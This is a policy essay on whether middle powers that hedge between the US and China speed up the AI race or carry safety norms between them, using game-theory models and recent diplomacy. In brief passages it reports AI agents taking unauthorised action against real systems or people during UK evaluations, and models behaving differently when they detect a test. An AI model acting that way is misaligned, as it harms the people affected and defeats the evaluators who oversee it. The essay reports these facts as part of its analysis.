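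In this example, a hedging state is worth 10 to whichever superpower becomes its main supplier. Either superpower can attach conditions to its offer, such as inspections to stop diversion or a duty to test models. These conditions protect the supplier, so a supplier that drops them gets 6 instead of 10. The state prefers an offer without conditions. If both offers have conditions, or neither does, each superpower has an even chance of becoming the main supplier. The table shows the average payoffs, with the American payoff first.

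| | China keeps its conditions | China drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps its conditions** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **The United States drops them** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

The United States does better by dropping its conditions whether China keeps its own (6 instead of 5) or drops them (3 instead of 0), and the same is true of China. So both drop their conditions, which gives the hedging state the lighter terms it wanted. Each gets 3, although each would have got 5 if both had kept them.

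The result depends on how much the conditions are worth to the superpowers. V is the value of the state, and k is what a superpower loses by dropping its conditions. A superpower gains by undercutting a rival that keeps its conditions only if k is less than half of V. If k is between half of V and V, each side keeps its conditions as long as it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. If k is greater than V, neither side drops any conditions. Superpowers that care more about influence than about safeguards will therefore drop conditions to undercut each other, and will do so faster for states they value highly.

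The game also assumes that the two offers are close substitutes, which is not true of advanced chips. A state that prefers Nvidia chips with inspections to Huawei chips without them will choose the United States anyway, so Washington would gain nothing by dropping the inspections. This fits what happened to G42, which had to remove Huawei equipment and accept monitoring, and to Malaysia, which faced stricter rules in November 2026 with no improvement in its terms. The two countries' AI models are much closer substitutes. Chinese developers give theirs away with few conditions, and American companies have begun releasing open models in response.

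Washington made its most important concession more because it expected China to compete for middle powers than because China had made them an actual offer. The administration sided with the Diffusion Rule's critics when Huawei had almost nothing to export, and even Malaysia's short-lived Huawei plan became an argument for faster American exports. A hedging state can evidently get one superpower to loosen its controls without a serious offer from the other.

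Competition with China for middle-power customers has probably sped up and increased American chip exports, but the evidence is mixed. Washington gave other reasons for most of its concessions, including the UAE's help in the war with Iran. There is no known case of Washington giving up an AI safety condition to win a customer, because its published chip deals contained none. The prospect of a Chinese offer may have discouraged officials from adding such conditions, but this would have left no evidence.

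### Mutual dependence and the cost of coercion

The remaining channels are supposed to slow the race. The argument from mutual dependence fails because fear of losing a shared supplier has not made the two sides build more slowly or more carefully. Dutch and South Korean reluctance to cut off China softened the fight over export controls, but both sides kept building. The net effect was probably to speed up AI development slightly, mostly in China, which kept older machines it would otherwise have lost.

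A superpower loses more by coercing a country that can turn to someone else. Kazakhstan seems to have benefited from this, while Malaysia, with no other source of comparable chips, did not. Even where this holds, hesitating to threaten Kazakhstan gives a superpower no reason to train its next model more slowly. If Washington holds back from enforcing chip controls, Chinese developers gain, and the race gets closer. There is no sign that this restraint on coercion has slowed AI development anywhere.

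| Case | World's computing power | American lead over China | American terms for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Small increase so far, with large plans | Little change, as American companies are the main tenants | Looser licensing for the UAE, with security conditions |
| Malaysia | Little change | Narrower until November 2026 | Tighter since November 2026 |
| South Korea and the Netherlands | Somewhat more, from Chinese factories | Narrower | Tighter, with more restrictions proposed |
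| Kazakhstan | None yet | None yet | A demand to choose, so far not enforced |
| Singapore's research agreements and the AI summits | None | None | No known effect |

Hedging has thus done more to narrow the lead than to increase the total. How much that matters depends on whether competitors take less care when the race is close, as many people in this debate assume.

### Whether a narrower lead makes rivals less careful

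The standard argument for that claim comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

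Suppose that everyone knows who is ahead, and that the leader's advantage in capability is Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ ÷ e, the highest level of safety it can choose without being overtaken. This level falls when its lead is smaller or enmity is greater.

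To apply this formula to the compute example with invented numbers, suppose the American lead is 0.4 when the ratio is 4 to 1, and enmity is 0.8. Suppose also that each doubling of computing power raises capability by the same amount. The lead then shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio.

| Ratio of computing power | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
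| 3.8 to 1 (one unit leaks) | 0.38 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 3 to 1 (five units leak) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 60% |

The percentages are useful only for comparison. Leakage on the scale suggested for Malaysia barely changes the result. At the larger scale, enmity would have to fall by about a fifth, from 0.8 to about 0.63, to restore the original level of safety. If trade with the same middle powers, or meetings they host, reduced enmity between the superpowers that much, hedging would have no net effect on the leader's care, but nobody has measured whether they do.

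In the model, when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, the size of the lead can't affect their decisions. A narrow lead can therefore alarm a government only if the government knows about it. With two teams, maximum enmity, and capability and safety counting equally, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows any capabilities and 67 percent when both know each other's and their own.

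Later models challenge several of these assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's victory can be as bad as disaster, but nothing can be worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows losing control of a superintelligent AI to be far worse for a state than losing to its rival. Each of the two states in the model either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. The paper finds that racing dominates when the states are nearly level, but the effect of a lead is more complicated under its formulas. The table covers the paper's case of a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, and expresses the harm from catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

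| How costly catastrophe must be before… | States are level | One state has a 73% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| both would keep to a mutual pause | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| the leader would pause while its rival races | 8.9 | 4.3 |

A leader with a comfortable advantage is more willing to stop unilaterally, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. But a state that is well behind has more to gain by racing while the leader waits, so it is harder to bring into an agreement. Leakage to China would therefore make American restraint less likely but could make a joint pause easier to keep. Which effect matters more depends on whether one expects safety to come from a responsible leader or from an agreement.

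In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rivals who can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The results depend mainly on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can happen. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, unlike the older one, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build up a lead before the other side reacts. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond.

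All of these models leave out the states that hedge. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be players. A third state that supplies both sides could change the lead, the enmity between them and what each side knows, all at once and in different directions.

A faster race can reduce safety even if the lead stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. If the next generation arrives twice as fast, they have half as long to do that. Added capacity is therefore more worrying than its present size suggests, because it shortens the time everyone has for safety work.

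The claim that a narrower lead makes rivals less careful is plausible but unproven. It is most convincing when the leader would otherwise have used its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and the leading American companies were still ahead when they weakened their promises to pause.

### Whether the race comes from inside the two countries

Most of the pressure to move fast might exist even if no third state hedged, because American laboratories compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much this competition matters. In its model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule for all three, they would take 69 months.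 Competition for the prize explains 44 or 65 percent of the additional risk from racing, depending on the assumed level of danger. Most of the rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others.

These figures are illustrative. Gan chose how strongly laboratories respond to the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed, which partly builds in the conclusion that the contest matters. The model does show that a dangerous race can occur without a foreign rival, and that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. Hedging states could therefore speed up the race indirectly by funding laboratories, and Gulf investors have put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If that money kept a competitor in the race that would otherwise have dropped out, it sped up the race more than a few thousand chips in the Gulf did.

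American policy has reinforced the domestic contest. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan notes has safety audits but no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Three days earlier, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had reported that the two governments would begin direct talks by November. Within a week of that report, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

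Some scholars doubt that China is racing at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and traces much of the race narrative to American companies and commentators. It adds that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the narrative persists because it benefits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. It also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Such rapid narrowing owes much to the spread of ideas and open models, which no permit system in Malaysia could have stopped.

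Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, takes the rivalry more seriously, describing the United States and China as competing to be first while other countries choose among different kinds of dependence. On that view, a hedging state mostly reacts to the race.

Hedging has had some effect on the race. Hedging states give each side a market to fear losing, and people who want faster exports or looser rules often cite them. They also gave Chinese developers access to chips they could not import. But if every middle power had sided with the United States in 2023, Chinese developers would have lost their rented chips in Johor and perhaps some of their lithography machines. They would still have had Huawei's processors, smuggled chips and, from 2026, the chance to buy H200s directly from Nvidia. The American lead would have been somewhat wider, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would still have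 been competing with one another, and it is hard to see why any of them would have slowed down.

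## Whether hedging states can carry safety norms between the blocs

Hedging has done little to slow the race, but states with ties to both superpowers might still make it safer by passing safety norms between them. Their success so far has been limited. American and Chinese scientists agreed on research priorities in Singapore, and summit hosts won both governments' support for texts that committed them to little. Research on how norms spread helps explain why these states have not achieved more.

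### How norms spread

The best-known account of how norms spread is the three-stage "norm life cycle" that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998. First, campaigners and committed governments persuade other states to adopt a norm. Once about a third of states have done so, many more may follow in a "cascade", often because they want other states to respect them. Eventually, officials take the norm for granted.

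The campaign against landmines followed this pattern. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty in Ottawa that December. Canada, a middle power, led the process, and neither the United States nor China has joined. The treaty still did good, because every army that gave up mines laid fewer of them. By contrast, if a hundred governments without frontier developers adopted a norm of testing frontier models before release, nobody would have to test any additional frontier models. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by calling some states "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China.

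Amitav Acharya, another political scientist, found in 2004 that local officials and experts reshape foreign norms to fit what they already believe, and reject those they cannot adapt. In the 1990s Southeast Asian governments accepted "cooperative security", which suited their habit of informal consultation. But they resisted a proposal to comment on one another's domestic affairs, which clashed with their rule of non-interference.

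Acharya's account fits what happened to the company pledges made in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed them, but later joined a Chinese set of commitments with similar language. Adaptation can also go wrong, as it did at India's summit, where the hosts fitted the agenda to developing countries' needs and the declaration no longer mentioned severe risks. A hedging state that wants to carry a safety norm has to make it acceptable to the other side without removing the part that limits the danger.

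### Tran's theory of brokerage

Neither account explains why two superpowers would need a third state's help. Tran's explanation starts with how hard AI systems are to understand. Some image classifiers, for example, labelled huskies as wolves because there was snow in the background, and different methods for explaining a model's output can contradict each other. Because nobody can fully explain a model and rivals cannot check each other, Tran expects the superpowers to value a third state that both trust to test and certify AI systems.

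The premise about opacity is sound, but opacity causes problems for the broker too. An evaluator who fails to get a model to help with a pathogen has not shown that it can't, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Tran's comparison with medicines is weaker here because a drug does not change its behavior when it is in a trial.

A country can sometimes check its rival's models without a broker. American government evaluators downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it without help from China or anyone else. Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the best American models, whose developers do not release the weights. How useful a broker would be therefore depends on what needs checking.

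| What needs checking | Can the rival check it alone? | What a third state could add |
|---|---|---|
| A released open-weight model | Yes, by downloading it | A second opinion |
| A proprietary model on sale | Partly, if the developer allows access from that country | Deeper tests, with the developer's permission |
| A model used only inside a company | No | Tests, if the developer and its government agree |
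| The amount of computing a training run used | Only roughly | An inspection, if the data centre is on its territory |

Tran is right that governments increasingly rely on procedures instead of explanations. China makes companies register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and the EU requires documentation and audits. Tran's American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the United States still has a government centre that tests models. These examples show authority moving to institutions, but the superpowers run their own institutions and have no obvious need to hand the work to Singapore or South Korea.

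A broker also needs access to unreleased models. No hedging state has publicly reported inspecting a closed frontier model before its release. Britain comes closest, since its AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But Britain is a founding member of Pax Silica and has no comparable access to unreleased Chinese models. The suspension of Fable in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off foreign users, including evaluators, within hours.

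Tran's three cases give the theory mixed support. South Korea obtained American waivers for its chip factories in China, which Tran compares to financial options because they delayed an irreversible choice. The waivers helped Korean companies sell memory but did nothing for AI safety. Singapore has matched its testing framework to the American one but has not publicly matched it to a Chinese one.

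According to Tran, India gains influence by changing how others define the problem, with phrases such as "AI for All". Tran expected India's 2026 summit to strengthen this role. But the summit showed that a state skilled enough to translate a safety norm can also replace it with one it prefers.

Tran's theory is best read as a description of what makes brokerage possible. Tran does not claim that a central position automatically gives a state leverage, or that the three governments follow a deliberate plan. Some hedging states host data centres, which may give them an advantage that Tran mentions only in passing. Malaysia and the UAE can send inspectors into buildings that American and Chinese companies use, and could certify how much computing a training run needed. Bucknall and colleagues rate this kind of verification as one of the easier forms of cooperation between rivals. The host would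 still have to persuade Washington, which controls its supply of chips, that the inspections would not leak secrets to Beijing.

### Leicht's case against trying

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that middle powers cannot shape how American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI, and that safety advocates hurt their own cause by asking them to try.

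Leicht argues that AI is now too prominent for a large market to impose rules on foreign companies the way it could in the past. That approach worked most easily when few politicians were paying attention. Mid-level officials settled the details, companies adapted, and by the time opponents organised, the rules were hard to remove. The EU's data protection law benefited from this. Now the US government watches closely who regulates its technology companies and can retaliate. If a European safety rule became a real burden, a developer could ask Washington to intervene. Leicht is equally doubtful about a campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations, because the UN cannot force a major power to do anything.

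Pushing for global safety rules through middle powers may do harm. In the United States, it lets opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import. In middle powers, advocates are asking governments worried about their own economies and security to use scarce leverage on a global cause. Leicht thinks this makes advocates less credible on matters that middle powers can control, such as defending against criminals who use AI, coping with lost jobs and tax revenue, and preventing conflicts that uneven access to AI might start. Global advocacy also competes with work on these problems for the same small pool of people and money.

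Leicht's objections apply mainly to outsiders who try to compel the United States, whereas brokerage relies on offers. Washington gave up no control over its companies when its standards agency matched its guidance to Singapore's, or when American researchers helped write the Singapore Consensus. But either superpower can ignore an offer.

Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House that global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on. If so, a test or reporting procedure that nobody uses today could quickly become valuable after such a crisis. Leicht responds to this defence of the UN red lines by arguing that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. But a government can copy a useful procedure without accepting anyone's authority, much as Chinese companies adopted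 language similar to Seoul's.

There is also little evidence of a backlash. Leicht acknowledges that Americans did not yet widely see the safety movement as trying to regulate them behind voters' backs. In September 2026 the Trump administration agreed to discuss AI risks with China itself, so foreign involvement had not made the subject politically off limits.

Leicht's argument is therefore most persuasive about binding rules that an American administration opposes. It is weaker against technical exchange, which middle powers can join with little sacrifice and without confronting anyone.

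### A plan to halt superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, want middle powers to use far more pressure. They have published a plan for stopping the development of superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities. As Leicht describes it, middle powers would first adopt this goal as a shared mission, then threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to make the United States, an ally of many of them, comply. They would have to stay united until it did.

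Leicht praises the plan for being honest about how much pressure would be needed, but sees no way for its members to back out and large rewards for any that defect. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the threat works only if ten states all hold firm, and each has a 90 percent chance of resisting American threats and offers, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is:

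0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent

A smaller group would have fewer members that could defect, and the Netherlands could stop deliveries of ASML's most advanced machines by itself, but it would then face all the retaliation. A larger group would spread the retaliation among its members, though Washington would have more governments to try to win over.

A state that carried out this plan would no longer be hedging. Hedging works as insurance because each superpower would rather keep trading with the state than drive it towards the other. A threat against the United States alone would help China and put the state on China's side. If the state threatened both, it would have no supplier to fall back on. In either case it would lose the trust it needs to act as a broker.

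The plan's supporters could answer that insurance against losing a supplier is worth very little if superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone. This argument is consistent, but its force depends on how likely a government thinks that catastrophe is. Most hedging states are trying to get more American chips, which suggests that their governments are not close to accepting the argument.

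### What middle powers have enacted

The rules middle powers have passed are much more cautious. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, which include the EU, most duties fall on companies that use AI and few on those that build the models. Prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI to make a weapon, for instance, applies only once somebody tries, whereas a ban on releasing a model with that ability would apply earlier.

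Governments have mostly given AI work to existing institutions. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define the term. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas studied, but only five have more than one in each. Wealth is a poor guide to how strict a country's rules will be, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for model providers.

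This is largely what Leicht would predict. Schwab and colleagues agree that individual middle powers cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but think they can build the practical systems to support such agreements. Incident reporting is one example. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct equivalent in EU law. Schwab and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses in the middle powers' rules, and no procedure for combining related incidents that are each too small to report. A hedging state could design a report format that covers these cases and that both American and Chinese officials could use, without having to inspect any model.

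### Whether EU rules changed developers' conduct

The EU is the best test of whether outside rules can change how developers behave, because it has a large market and the only binding evaluation duty among the twenty jurisdictions. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the initial signatories.

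The American signatures are hard to interpret because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and a Californian law passed in 2025 covers much of the same ground. Leicht calls the code's safety chapter a very effective tool, but doubts that it added enough to the Californian law to justify the effort. The code did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from weakening their promises to pause.

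A developer can also respond to a strict market by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about data protection, but it shows that a company can satisfy or avoid European regulators without changing a model everywhere.

European influence over Chinese open-weight models is weaker still. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but anyone could still download the model. European officials can punish a company selling a service in the EU much more easily than they can control files that are already public.

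The EU's safety rules have probably led American developers to document their models more fully and share more information with European officials. There is no clear public example of an American or Chinese developer delaying or altering a frontier model because of these rules. This does not show that the EU cannot bring about such changes, since the Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin only in August 2026.

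### The superpowers' own talks

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety directly. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risks.

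No official AI dialogue followed for two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how quickly AI had advanced. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Officials discussed AI again in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that officials also proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

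The two leaders approved the warning channel in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China's State Council to "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference could cause trouble if officials ever have to define which incidents the channel covers.

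Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later there was still no public information about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. The dialogue was due to meet in November, but it is unclear whether a formal session took place.

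Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain, because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even the narrower version goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither country had endorsed the principles on military AI that Spain promoted in February, so they reached a similar position without signing a middle power's text.

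### Safety in parallel and China's safety body

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding agreements between the United States and China are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and officials would share warnings and methods that help both sides.

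Sheehan would judge each exchange by its balance of benefits. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, even an adversary should have it. When a testing method is too sensitive to share, officials could discuss their general approach. They would not have to trust each other's promises, because they could tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan would reject the deal if China offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, since a half-hearted concession would not solve a difficult technical problem.

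If Sheehan is right, Tran's broker is less necessary than it seems. Rivals who cannot verify each other may still learn enough from direct talks to be less afraid. This might also ease the pressure to race, because officials who know nothing about the other side's precautions tend to assume it takes none.

The talks need competent agencies behind them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". In China, different organisations hold the expertise and the authority. The country's closest counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory,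 that represents China in discussions abroad but cannot regulate companies. The Cyberspace Administration can, and it oversees mandatory registration and testing, but Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules mainly aimed to control information online. American officials who want to compare tests for dangerous capabilities may need to talk to both bodies.

### What is left for third states

Direct talks between the United States and China reduce the need for a go-between, but they can stop. During the two years without official talks, Singapore hosted the first meeting on its Consensus and several countries invited both sides to summits. A middle power that keeps scientists and officials in contact through such a gap gives the superpowers a fallback. This contact is most useful when relations are worst, which is also when Washington is most likely to object to a partner's ties to China.

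Third states may also be the first to notice an incident. Suppose Humain's Arabic model, which a Chinese company built and could run on American chips, helped someone attack a bank in Riyadh. Saudi officials would probably know before anyone in Washington or Beijing, and it would not be obvious which superpower should warn the other. The announced channel connects only the American and Chinese governments. Brookings lists expansion to international cooperation among the issues the dialogue has not settled. A common procedure for reports from third states would be a modest start.

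Hedging states could also help with testing, and Singapore already has contacts with several members of the Chinese safety association. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry that the United States may not regulate its most advanced models enough. American officials have similar doubts about China, so both sides might learn from jointly designed tests of open models.

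### How far each case got

The table shows how far each case had got by early December 2026 at the three levels on which a safety norm can spread.

| Case | Shared text | Comparable tests | Change in developers' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan | None | None | None known |
| South Korea and the Netherlands, as chip suppliers | None | None | None known |
| Singapore | None between governments, but scientists from both sides agreed on priorities | Joint tests with the United States and its allies, without China | None known |
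| Summit hosts | General texts at Bletchley, The Hague and New Delhi | A testing network without China | Most American signatories of the Seoul pledges published safety frameworks, but the Chinese signatories did not |
| EU rules | None | None with China | Probably more documentation from American developers |
| Direct US–China talks | A channel for incidents, and human control of military AI by Bessent's account | An exchange of methods planned | None known |

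The states with the most balanced ties have done the least to spread safety norms. Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs, and Malaysia hosted computing for both, but neither has a leading institute for testing frontier models or has made safety a priority in its dealings with the superpowers. Britain and South Korea have achieved more, and both are American allies with strong technical institutions. Expertise and government interest in safety seem to matter more than balanced ties with Washington and Beijing.

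Singapore is the main exception, since it has the expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. It has worked mostly on making tests comparable, where a middle power has the most to offer. The superpowers can now negotiate a shared text themselves, and no hedging state can make a developer in California or Hangzhou withhold a model.
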